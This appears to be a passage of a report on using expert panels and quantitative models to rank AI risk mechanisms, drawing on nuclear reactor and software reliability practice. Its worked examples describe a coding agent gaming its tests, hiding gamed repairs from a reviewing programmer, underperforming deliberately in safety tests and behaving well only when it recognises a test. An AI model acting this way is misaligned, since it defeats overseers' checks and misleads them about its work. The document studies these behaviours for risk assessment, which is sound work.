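A panel of AI experts can be unbalanced simply because of who is available. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 experts, held in 2023 and early 2024. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a historically influential safety organisation, was available, although many interviewees criticised it. All the interviewees already took the idea of an AI catastrophe at least somewhat seriously. An organiser can reduce this problem by inviting people from opposing camps, recording who declined and reporting each group's answers separately. The Forecasting Research Institute reports groups separately in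 the monthly surveys described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), comparing AI experts with the public and with "superforecasters", people with an unusually good forecasting record.

Experts may also answer different questions without noticing, as happened in the 17 interviews. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what percentage of panellists would choose a slow, moderate or rapid scenario as the best match for AI progress by the end of 2030. An answer of 20% for the rapid scenario could mean that the panellist gives it a 20% chance, or that they are sure the evidence will be mixed and a fifth of the panel will read it as rapid. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after readers pointed out an error over this framing. Trying the questions on a few people first and asking them to explain their answers takes less work than revising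 a report.

### Errors that experts share

People tend to stay close to the first number they see, which psychologists call *anchoring*. The spent-fuel panel's briefing paper, for example, already contained a ranking. The usual remedy is a Delphi study, in which experts first answer alone. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed ten techniques from other industries and strongly recommended the Delphi study.

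The evidence that anonymous rounds reduce anchoring is indirect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. The median of their forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. This is a good reason to collect many separate answers, but it doesn't show how much anonymous rounds reduce anchoring. An organiser could measure that by showing half the panel a high starting figure and the other half a low one.

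Averaging works because independent errors partly cancel out. Experts who trained in the same departments and read the same papers will share some errors, and these do not cancel. If each expert's error has standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ, the variance of the average of n experts is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten experts together are as accurate as 1.8 independent ones, and a group of any size is no more accurate than two independent experts. If the organiser recruits more widely and the correlation falls to 0.2, ten experts are as accurate as 3.6 independent ones. But people with different job titles can still make the same error. In the 2022 tournament, both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated progress in AI.

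An average can also hide disagreement, as it would have with the spent-fuel panel's split vote. Even people who give similar forecasts can disagree about the reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that some panellists attributed the rapid building of data centres to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in much more revenue. Publishing the full range of answers with the reasons shows a funder which dispute a study could settle, though it does not make anyone more accurate.

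Experts' enthusiasm for their own field may be the hardest bias to remove, and O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check for it in their anonymous survey. One remedy is to have each expert also rate a few neighbouring areas. If specialists rate an area's importance at 4.6 out of 5 and experts in neighbouring areas rate it at 3.8, the gap might reflect favouritism or something only the specialists know. The comparison identifies ratings that need a closer look, but only later results can show which group was right.

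### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke's *classical model* gives more weight to experts who do well on *seed questions*, whose answers the organiser knows and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three numbers, which they think have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of exceeding the true value. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bands. If an expert is well calibrated, then over 20 questions about one true value should fall in the lowest band, nine in each of the middle bands and one in the highest.

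The table shows three invented experts.

| | True values in each band | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert A** | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 0.8 | 64% |
| **Expert B** | 2, 7, 8, 3 | 0.27 | 1.6 | 35% |
| **Expert C** | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.4 | 1% |

The calibration score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss by at least this much through bad luck. To calculate it, let sᵢ be the share of true values in band i and pᵢ the share that should be there (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05). With N questions, the size of the miss is

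2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

and the score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds it. Eight of the 20 true values fell outside expert C's 90% ranges, when only two should have. This gives a miss of 12.4 and a score of 0.006.

The information score is higher for narrower ranges. It is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ), where rᵢ is the share of all plausible values in band i. The scores in the table correspond to 90% ranges that cover roughly 30%, 12% and 5% of the plausible values.

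An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information. The calibration scores differ by a factor of about 160 and the information scores by a factor of only three, so expert C's precision can't make up for poor calibration. Suppose the three experts' average estimates of how often a coding agent will game its tests in a new codebase are 10%, 6% and 1%. Equal weights give a combined estimate of 5.7%, and Cooke's weights give 8.5%.

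Cooke and his colleague Louis Goossens compared this method with equal weights and with relying on the single best expert. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), Cooke's method did best in 27 of 45 studies and beat equal weights in 44. But they scored all three approaches with the method's own formula, on the same seed questions that had set the weights, so the comparison didn't test how well those weights work on new questions.

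*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) avoids this problem by testing the weights on new questions, although its experts are simulated. With eight experts and 20 seed questions, performance weights reduced the average error score by 13 to 19% compared with equal weights. An optimised version of the method put almost all the weight on one or two experts and gained little or nothing. So it seems sensible to use performance weights without optimising them.

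Weights based on 20 questions are also unstable. If one of expert B's three high misses had fallen just inside the range, B's calibration score would have risen from 0.27 to 0.57 and B's weight from 35% to 53%. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements, which is more than any human panel will make.

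Results from panels of AI systems suggest that picking forecasters by their record can help more than adding forecasters, at least when there are plenty of questions to judge them on. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used Cooke's method to combine several language models' answers to exam questions. Accuracy rose from 85.85% with five seed questions (test questions with known answers) per subject to 87.42% with fifty. With only five, a simpler weighting did better, at 86.52%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a forecasting tournament in which a team of the ten best AI forecasters finished almost level with ten professionals, while a team of all 274 AI forecasters did much worse.

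### Why AI has few seed questions

A seed question should resemble the question the panel cares about, and the experts must not already know the answer. Reactor engineers can use measurements from an experiment that the panel hasn't seen. Similar data are harder to find for AI mechanisms. To measure how much reward hacking adds to an agent's faulty repairs, someone has to compare the agent with and without reward hacking. If they publish the result, the experts have probably read it. A two-year-old result works only if the experts have all forgotten it, and it concerns a model that few people still use.

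Questions about the outcomes people fear most have no known answers to test experts against. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) say in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that there is little data even on harms that have already happened and are directly linked to AI.

AI companies could help by letting a panel of experts predict the results of safety tests before publishing them. Twenty predictions on questions such as how often new models game tests would be enough to give each expert's scores a rough weight. These predictions would measure how well each expert understands models' behaviour in tests, but not outside them.

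### How well have AI experts predicted progress?

Most of the evidence on AI experts' forecasts concerns benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the progress that later occurred on four AI questions, and superforecasters gave it 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Yet participants overestimated progress in climate technology. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

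Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters didn't beat the simple rules of assuming no change or assuming the current trend would continue. The median forecast may have been slightly better than assuming no change, but it didn't beat assuming the trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which such rules predict well.

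The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 results show the same underestimation of AI. In late 2025 the institute asked its panel about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted that the best system would solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

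This example is less dramatic than it looks, because the set had only 15 problems. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 solved five, while the four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. With so few problems, a score of 33% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Still, the experts had expected AI to take five years to reach this score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's updated forecasts of when AI will match people at most work, but nobody can score those yet.

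Other checks of forecasts found smaller errors, some of them in the opposite direction. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for 2025 was about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. It was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, apparently in part because some forecasters judged the test to be hard and didn't extend the existing trend. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, which had predicted very fast progress. They found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as they had predicted, and later raised this figure to about 75%.

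Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts of AI progress over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it somewhat less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. This is weak evidence that company heads are better forecasters, because anyone who always predicts fast progress will look good when progress is fast. Benchmark scores also tend to rise together, so a dozen correct forecasts from one period may amount to little more than one correct guess about the pace.

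### From benchmarks to importance

Experts' accuracy in forecasting benchmark results matters for their importance scores mainly because many mechanisms only work in capable systems. For example, a model can't deliberately underperform in a safety test unless it can recognise the test. Suppose deliberate underperformance would add 4 percentage points to the rate of unauthorised actions once models could do it reliably. An expert who sees a 10% chance of models reaching that ability within the scenario's time horizon would expect it to add 0.4 points on average. If the right probability is 50%, it adds 2 points, and the expert's importance score is too low by a factor of five. A panel can separate judgements of importance from forecasts of ability by asking experts how much a mechanism would matter at a stated level of ability, and taking the probability of reaching that level from the best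 available forecasts.

The remaining judgement is about cause and effect, and skill at forecasting benchmarks is little evidence of skill at that. A benchmark forecast is about what will happen, a conditional forecast is about what will happen if something else does, and an importance score is about what would change if a mechanism were absent. Suppose an agent games its tests mostly on difficult jobs. Repairs with gamed tests will then be faulty more often, but many of those jobs would have gone wrong anyway. Someone could predict this pattern perfectly and still overestimate how much stopping the gaming would help.

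Being good at ordinary forecasts also doesn't guarantee being good at conditional ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test by the Forecasting Research Institute in which AI forecasters from about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions. Human experts may not have the same weakness, but it isn't safe to assume so.

In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were not reliably more or less worried than the others. Some estimates of the risk may still be better than others, but we can't use these scores to choose between them.

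### Calculating importance

Engineers with a model of a system can change one mechanism in it and see how much the figure of merit changes. The European Food Safety Authority's guidance, *Prioritising uncertainties*, treats expert scales as a simple approximation and calculation as the rigorous option when a quantitative model exists.

Suppose a programmer now reads the coding agent's repairs. Let m be the share of repairs that contain ordinary mistakes, g the share that game the tests, and r the share of those gaming the tests that the programmer catches. If nobody catches the ordinary mistakes, the share of faulty repairs is F = m + g(1 − r). The numbers below are invented.

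| Input | Estimate | Change in F if absent | Change in F if off by one standard deviation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes (m) | 1% ± 0.2 | −1 point | 0.2 points | 2% |
| Gamed tests (g) | 5% ± 2 | −2 points | 0.8 points | 38% |
| Gamed repairs caught (r) | 60% ± 20 | +3 points | 1.0 point | 60% |

The estimate of F is 1% + 5% × 0.4 = 3%. The third column measures importance. The last two also take account of how well each input is known, using a standard approximation for small, independent errors:

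Var(F) ≈ Σ (∂F/∂xᵢ)² × σᵢ².

The slope ∂F/∂xᵢ shows how strongly an input affects the result, and the standard deviation σᵢ shows how poorly people know that input. Multiplying the two combines importance with ignorance. This product is very unreliable when panels use grades, but it works here because both factors are measured quantities. In this example, the company would learn most by measuring how many gamed repairs the programmer catches.

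Changing one input at a time can mislead when inputs interact. For example, if the programmer caught every gamed repair, the gaming rate would not affect F. Engineers therefore often vary all the inputs together at random, or repeat the one-at-a-time changes from many starting points.

### Two calculated versions of PIRT

Buongiorno and Yurko (2011), in *Quantitative Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (QPIRT) for Reactor Safety Analysis*, wanted to know how uncertainty in hundreds of inputs would affect a simulation, but the program was too slow to vary them all. Engineers normally used an expert panel's ranking to choose which inputs to vary. Buongiorno and Yurko replaced the panel's ranking with one from the program itself, arguing that the choice should reflect which processes dominate in its calculations.

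*Quantitative Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (QPIRT) for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (Buongiorno and Yurko, 2012) applied the idea to a reactor that loses its main supply of water to the steam generators. Buongiorno and Yurko first evaluated the program's governing equations at typical values to see which phenomena controlled the result. They then went through the formulas for those phenomena to find the inputs that contributed most to the uncertainty, and used a statistical test to discard the rest.

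Gol-Mohamad and colleagues still relied on experts but scored importance and uncertainty separately. They used pairwise comparisons to rank phenomena by their importance to the peak temperature of the fuel cladding. Then they judged from experiments and simulations how far to trust the formulas for each phenomenon. In their scheme, importance affects the average predicted temperature, and uncertainty affects the spread around that average. Decay heat, for example, matters a lot but is well understood, so it adds little to the spread.

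The paper applies this method to an experiment at a 50-megawatt test reactor. The weight of the heat stored in the fuel fell from 0.735 in the first phase of the accident to 0.068 in the last, while that of decay heat rose from 0.058 to 0.363. Nine phenomena scored at least medium on both importance and uncertainty. The paper describes the exercise as a demonstration that needs more expertise to confirm. It also defines its uncertainty scale inconsistently, since a high rank means in most places that the formulas are unreliable, but in one place that knowledge is sufficient. A panel that reversed the scale in this way while scoring would recommend research on topics that are already well understood.

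Few studies seem to have compared a panel's ranking directly with a calculated one. The standard procedure includes a sensitivity study to check the panel's scores, but this doesn't involve producing a full ranking independently and counting the disagreements. Loss of the steam generators' water supply would be a good test case, because Dimenna and Larson's engineers ranked the phenomena in such an accident and Buongiorno and Yurko calculated a ranking for one. For a fair test, both rankings would need to use the same reactor, assumptions about backup water and figure of merit.

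Even then, a disagreement wouldn't show which ranking was wrong. The panel tries to judge which phenomena matter in a reactor. The calculated ranking depends on how the program models those phenomena, so if the program underestimates one, the ranking will too.

### Risk models of AI

Several groups are now building similar models for AI. Murray and his colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. They first estimate the risk without AI, then ask experts how much an AI system with a given benchmark score would change each factor. Experts give a best guess and a range, and the team runs thousands of random simulations to combine them into a range for the total.

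Suppose 50 groups each attempt four cyberattacks a year. Each attack has three stages, with success rates of 50%, 20% and 10%, and a successful attack causes $2 million of damage. The expected damage is 50 × 4 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × $2 million, or $4 million a year. A given percentage change in any of these six factors changes the total by the same percentage, but people know some factors better than others. If the number of groups is uncertain by a factor of 1.5 and the success rate of the last stage by a factor of 10, the last stage contributes about 97% of the combined uncertainty from those two factors (measured as variance on a logarithmic scale). Murray and colleagues propose using their models this way to decide where further testing of AI systems would help most.

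But experts supply both the best guess of 10% and the range around it. Because data are scarce, the method turns a broad judgement about risk into several narrow ones, which are easier to check. If a model predicts that AI will increase the damage tenfold and the recorded damage barely changes, someone can find the faulty factor. Multiplying narrow judgements can also compound a shared bias. If experts overestimate each of the six factors by 50%, the total will be more than 11 times the correct figure.

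Murray and his colleagues are also exploring language models as a substitute for scarce human experts, after checking the models' answers against people's. The tournament results make this more plausible for ordinary forecasts, but how much an AI system would help an attacker is a causal question. Models that learned from much the same text will also share many errors, and ten answers from one model are less independent than answers from ten experts.

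Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) think precise probabilities are unrealistic without historical data, so in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* their assessors place likelihood and severity in broader bands, which can each cover a factor of ten or more. These bands reflect the uncertainty better, but two mechanisms in the same band could differ in importance by a factor of ten.

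### Mechanisms that the model leaves out

A calculation cannot score a mechanism that its model leaves out. In the formula for the coding agent, the programmer catches a fixed share of gamed repairs. If the agent learned to make gamed repairs look normal, that share would fall, but the formula has no term for this learning, so varying m, g and r even a million times would not reveal it.

This problem may be worse for AI than for reactors. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that an AI system can create new ways of failing that the diagram leaves out. They therefore have assessors work systematically through a system's abilities, its knowledge and what it can access, and leave a margin for unforeseen risks. Koessler and Schuett doubt that fault trees and event trees, the usual diagrams for tracing how accidents happen, are enough on their own for catastrophic risks from AI. They argue that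 those risks also involve politics, economics and interactions between events.

For common failures, a company can look for missing mechanisms by comparing the predicted failure rate with the actual one. If the formula predicts that 3% of repairs will be faulty and the true figure is 5%, either an estimate is wrong or the formula leaves out a mechanism. The company can measure m, g and r directly, and if the estimates were right, it should ask a panel what the formula might be missing. Nobody can do this check for a catastrophe that has never happened, so people still have to list the mechanisms and judge the ones that no model includes.

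## How do software systems and trained models differ from physical ones?

A panel that ranks mechanisms in a reactor can rely on physics even when nobody has tested the exact accident. A panel has much less to rely on with ordinary software, and even less with a trained model, an AI system whose behaviour comes from training data instead of rules written by programmers. But people can copy, repeat and take apart a model in ways that are impossible with a reactor. These differences affect both scores and whether a panel can trust its list of mechanisms.

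### What physics gives a panel

Conservation laws let engineers calculate an upper limit on an effect without knowing in detail how it works. A few hours after a 3,000-megawatt (thermal) reactor shuts down, radioactive decay still heats the fuel at very roughly 1% of full power, or 30 megawatts. Turning a kilogram of hot water into steam at atmospheric pressure takes about 2.3 megajoules, so this heat can boil away at most about 13 kilograms a second, whatever route it takes. If nothing leaks and the pumps supply 50 kilograms a second, a panel concerned only with the total amount of water can give every detail of the boiling a low importance score, even those nobody understands. Engineers must also include other sources of heat, such as metal reacting with steam, but they can calculate limits for those in the same way.

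Physical systems also mostly respond smoothly to change. If the fuel stays cool enough with the pumps at 80% and at 90% of full flow, it will almost certainly stay cool enough at 85%, so a few tests cover many cases. Some responses do change abruptly at a threshold. For example, when a film of steam covers the fuel, heat leaves it much more slowly and its temperature jumps. But engineers have found many of these thresholds by experiment and can keep a margin below them.

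Engineers can measure failure rates for parts that wear out. If a set of pumps has run for 4 million hours in total and failed 12 times, the rate is 3 failures per million hours. Next year's rate should be similar if the pumps and their maintenance stay the same.

Scaling rules let engineers apply results from a small test rig to a full reactor. Imagine a rig as tall as the reactor but with a hundredth of its cross-section, so that it holds a hundredth of the water. If an electric heater supplies a hundredth of the power, the water warms as fast as it would in the reactor, because the rate of warming is

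dT/dt = P / (m × c),

where P is the heating power, m is the mass of water and c is the heat needed to warm a kilogram by one degree. Dividing both P and m by 100 changes nothing. The rig does get some things wrong. Its wall is a tenth as long around but encloses only a hundredth of the water, so each kilogram is in contact with ten times as much wall and loses heat through it about ten times as fast. Engineers can calculate this error in advance and correct for it, for instance by heating the wall.

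All of this improves a panel's state of knowledge, because its members can predict effects nobody has measured directly. Conservation laws also justify some low importance scores. Most of what happens in a reactor comes from fairly few basic processes, which gives a panel a good starting point for its list.

These advantages don't apply to mistakes in a plant's design. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that any very complex system can contain subtle design faults. They reject the suggestion to avoid software's problems by building the same functions in hardware, because equally complex hardware may be just as hard to check.

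### Software fails by design

A program doesn't wear out. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, explain that its faults are there from the first day. Failures still look random from outside because the inputs vary. If each input has a chance p of triggering a fault, the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is

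1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The value of p depends on the inputs as well as the program. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure from one setting to another. A panel therefore has to describe the expected inputs in its scenario before it can sensibly score the state of knowledge.

In software, a small change in an input can have a large effect. A counter that stores its total in 16 bits works correctly up to 65,535 and then returns to zero, and a test at 60,000 would not reveal this. A bridge built for twice its expected load has a margin against many errors, but software usually has no equivalent of load, so engineers can't guard against such faults by making a program stronger. The importance of a software fault also has little to do with its size, so a panel can't dismiss one because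 it is a single wrong character.

Backups are also less useful. If a plant has two pumps that each independently fail to start 1% of the time, both will fail 1 time in 10,000. Two copies of a program that receive the same input will fail together, so the second copy gives no protection against design faults.

Engineers have tried to solve this by having separate teams write the same program. Butler and Finelli calculate that if three versions each fail once in a million runs, their failures are independent, and the system uses the majority's output, the system will fail about 3 times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

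Versions of a program can fail together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for all of them. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and two versions each fail on 10% of the hard inputs, independently, and on no others. Each version then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. If their failures were completely independent across all inputs, both would fail on one input in a million. Instead, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of inputs, or one in 10,000.

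Whether shared faults make a mechanism more important depends on how importance is measured. Suppose 1,000 customers each have a 1% chance of a serious failure this year. If the failures are independent, about ten customers will have one, and the chance that 100 will is practically zero. If all the failures come from one shared fault, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 customers will have one. The average is ten in both cases, so a panel that scores importance by the average number of failures would miss the difference.

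### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

The best-known requirement for critical systems on civil airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a system would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

To demonstrate this rate by testing, engineers would run the software in realistic conditions and hope for no failures. If the true rate is λ per hour, the chance of no failures in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ, the test has to be long enough that software with exactly that rate would pass only 5% of the time:

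e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

For a rate of 10⁻⁹, T is about 3 billion hours. The table gives the time for other rates, with one copy of the software and with 10,000 copies running in parallel on different inputs.

| Failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One copy | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 18 minutes |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 30 hours |
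| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 34 years |

If the software fails once during the test, the total test time needed to demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour rises to about 4.7 billion hours. If engineers then fix the fault, they have a new program, and Littlewood and Strigini argue that only another long run without failures can show that the fix didn't introduce a worse fault.

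Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could save time by extrapolating from how the failure rate falls during debugging. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after engineers had removed one fault and on 0.08% after they had removed six. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the failure rate a flight-control system might need, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running the program. They would also have to assume that a trend fitted mostly to rates of around one in a thousand still holds at three in a quadrillion.

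Another statistical approach leads to the same conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all we know about a program is that it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting another million. Claiming a higher chance requires other evidence, such as a mathematical proof or the record of very similar programs, and Littlewood and Strigini doubt that either is usually strong enough.

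Testing works much better when the required failure rate is higher. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that engineers can justify scientifically "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability by testing.

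Systems that rarely have to act are also easier to test. Butler and Finelli estimate that if each test takes 0.1 seconds, the expected testing time before a failure falls from 1.1 million years for a system with ten inputs a second to 1.3 years for a system with one input a day. They warn that checking whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it.

A company can therefore learn a lot about an AI agent's common failures by testing it. If the agent does 300 independent repair jobs without gaming a test, the company can be 95% confident that it games tests on less than about 1% of similar jobs. But if the figure of merit is the chance of a catastrophe, tests without failures are weak evidence and shouldn't raise a panel's knowledge score much.

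### What failure records can and can't support

Records from working plants might provide the operating hours that testing can't. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026), in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, searched two sets of US records to see whether they could estimate failure rates for digital control equipment. Among 1,580 reports that plants filed with the NRC from 2016 to 2023, they found 43 digital events, 23 related to hardware and 20 to software. In a larger industry database covering 1997 to 2023, they found 636 possible events, of which 489 involved hardware and 178 involved software, with 31 counted in both groups.

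These counts don't give reliable failure rates for components, because the records don't consistently include the number of devices, how long they ran or how often they had to act. If the 178 software-related events came from 2,000 devices, the failure rate per device would be ten times as high as if they came from 20,000.

The records also lack a specific cause for 61% of the software-related events and 89% of the hardware-related ones. That leaves 69 software-related events and 56 hardware-related ones with known causes. Someone who studied only these might conclude that software was the bigger problem, although 77% of all the events involved hardware.

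In the NRC reports, the share of digital events rose from 1.4% in 2016 to 5.6% in 2023. But there were only 43 digital events in those eight years, about five a year, so a few extra reports could account for much of the rise. Digital failures caused 19 unexpected reactor shutdowns, about 5.6% of all those in the period. A shutdown usually means the plant has protected itself, so this figure is poor evidence about the risk of an accident.

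The records are most useful for listing mechanisms. A panel can learn from them that processors freeze, lose communication and send wrong outputs, and which systems this has affected. They are less useful for scoring importance. Radiation monitors and the plants' process computers account for more than half of the events in the larger database, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating frequency as risk because many of these systems only monitor the plant or support its operators.

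NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* explains why engineers worry about common-cause failures in digital controls, where one cause could disable several parts at once. Older analogue controls typically have a separate circuit for each function, whereas digital ones may run many functions on shared computers with some of the same software. An earlier search of reports from 2005 to 2016 found 97 digital events, 18 of which were confirmed or potential common-cause failures.

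A database of AI incidents would have the same weakness as these records unless companies also published how much work their systems had done. A hundred reports of deleted files would suggest a high failure rate if the systems had done a thousand jobs, but a very low one if they had done a billion.

### What training changes

Ordinary software usually has a specification that engineers can compare with what the program does. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) explains that AI systems often lack a complete one because companies use them for tasks such as recognising objects in pictures, where nobody can write down the right answer for every input. If engineers could, they could probably write an ordinary program instead. Adelard, a safety consultancy, wrote the report for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), so it is a contractor's advice and not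 ONR policy.

The training data therefore has to serve as the specification, and it may not match what the designers intended. Adelard gives the example of a system meant to find abnormalities in medical scans that instead learns to find the name of the hospital that supplied most of the abnormal scans.

The lack of a specification mainly affects the importance score, because a panel has to decide which outcomes are bad instead of counting every departure from the specification as a failure. If the coding agent fixes a fault by deleting a feature that hardly anyone uses, one expert may call the repair a success and another may call it damage. They could then give the same mechanism different scores even though they agree about what the agent does.

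Testing is also less informative for AI systems than for ordinary programs. If an ordinary program should sound an alarm above 300 °C, testers try 299, 300 and 301, and assume that it works at 150. Adelard reports that AI systems sometimes fail far from any boundary that a tester would think to check. People may also have to judge each output. To support a claim that the failure rate is at most one in a million, they would need about 3 million outputs without a failure. At a minute each, checking them would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 years for one full-time worker.

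An engineer who replaces a valve can usually limit retesting to the parts that the valve affects. Retraining a model to correct one error can change its response to any input, including inputs it previously handled correctly. Adelard says that even the order of the training data can significantly affect the result, and that any change to what goes into training will probably require complete revalidation. It thinks companies probably can't justify the safety of a system that keeps learning while in use.

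A knowledge score therefore applies to a particular version, and evidence about that version is weaker evidence about the next one. The importance score can change too, for instance if a new version of the coding agent can find test files that the old one couldn't.

A developer's record of safe models is weak evidence that the next one will be safe. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n attempts. If the attempts are alike and nobody has any other information, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe models, this is 11/12, or 92%, which is too low for anything that must not fail. Even for ordinary software, they think it is optimistic to assume that the attempts are alike.

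**Recognising tests.** A pump works the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but software can detect a test and behave differently. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted diesel cars with software that turned the emissions controls fully on only when it detected an emissions test. Engineers had written those instructions, so other engineers could in principle find them in the code. A trained model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, and reading its code would not reveal an explicit instruction to do so.

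Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. If it passes all 3,000 tests, only about 300 are evidence of how it behaves at work, so the company can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 1%, not 0.1%. If nobody knows what share of tests the model recognises, the company can't calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. Evaluation awareness therefore lowers the knowledge score of every mechanism that people study by watching a model in tests.

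A reactor's list of mechanisms comes from a known set of parts and processes, but an AI system's list grows as the system gains abilities, because many mechanisms work only in capable models. A panel should therefore expect to add mechanisms whenever a model becomes more capable, even if nothing has gone wrong.

Adelard recommends collecting the ways AI systems go wrong, along with "guidewords" for finding them. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers use guidewords to ask what would happen if each flow in a plant stopped, was too great or reversed. For the coding agent, they might ask what would happen if it made no repair, changed too much or changed the wrong file. Engineers would need new guidewords for answers that look right but aren't, and for actions that nobody realised the agent could take.

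Designers can partly make up for these gaps by limiting what a system can do. A spending cap that the company enforces outside the model justifies a low importance score for overspending, just as the lack of a network connection does for malicious web pages. But the cap doesn't stop the model from deleting files, and someone may have set it up wrongly, whereas energy conservation applies to every route that heat can take.

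### What is easier with a model

A developer can copy a model exactly and run the copies as many times as its budget allows, so it can directly measure how important a cause of failure is. Suppose it gives a coding agent the same 1,000 repair jobs twice, and locks the test files the second time so that the agent can't rewrite them. If the agent makes 60 faulty repairs the first time and 40 the second, this form of reward hacking accounts for about 2 percentage points of the failure rate.

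Using the same jobs both times also makes the estimate more precise. With two separate sets of 1,000 jobs, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.0 points. But if 25 of the jobs changed from faulty to sound and 5 changed from sound to faulty, the standard error is

√(25 + 5 − 20²/1,000) / 1,000, or about 0.5 points.

Nobody can replay a reactor accident like this. Sensitivity studies in a simulation come closest, but they depend on the simulation being right. The experiment with the agent uses the real system, but its result covers only the chosen jobs and holds only if locking the files doesn't change the agent's behaviour in some other way. The company also still needs to vary the inputs, because 10,000 exact copies doing the same job amount to one test if the model's output contains no randomness.

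Engineers can also record every number inside a model while it works, and change some of them to see what happens. A reactor has instruments only at certain points, and a severe accident may destroy them. But engineers often don't know what a model's numbers mean. Adelard says that the vast majority of models aren't explainable enough for people to understand how they turn inputs into outputs, so testing from the outside is one of the few options. In a companion report, *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), Adelard asks whether the reasoning that some models write out really explains their decisions or only makes them easier to trace. Access to internal states will improve the knowledge score only when it helps someone predict what a model will do, and outside researchers may not have that access.

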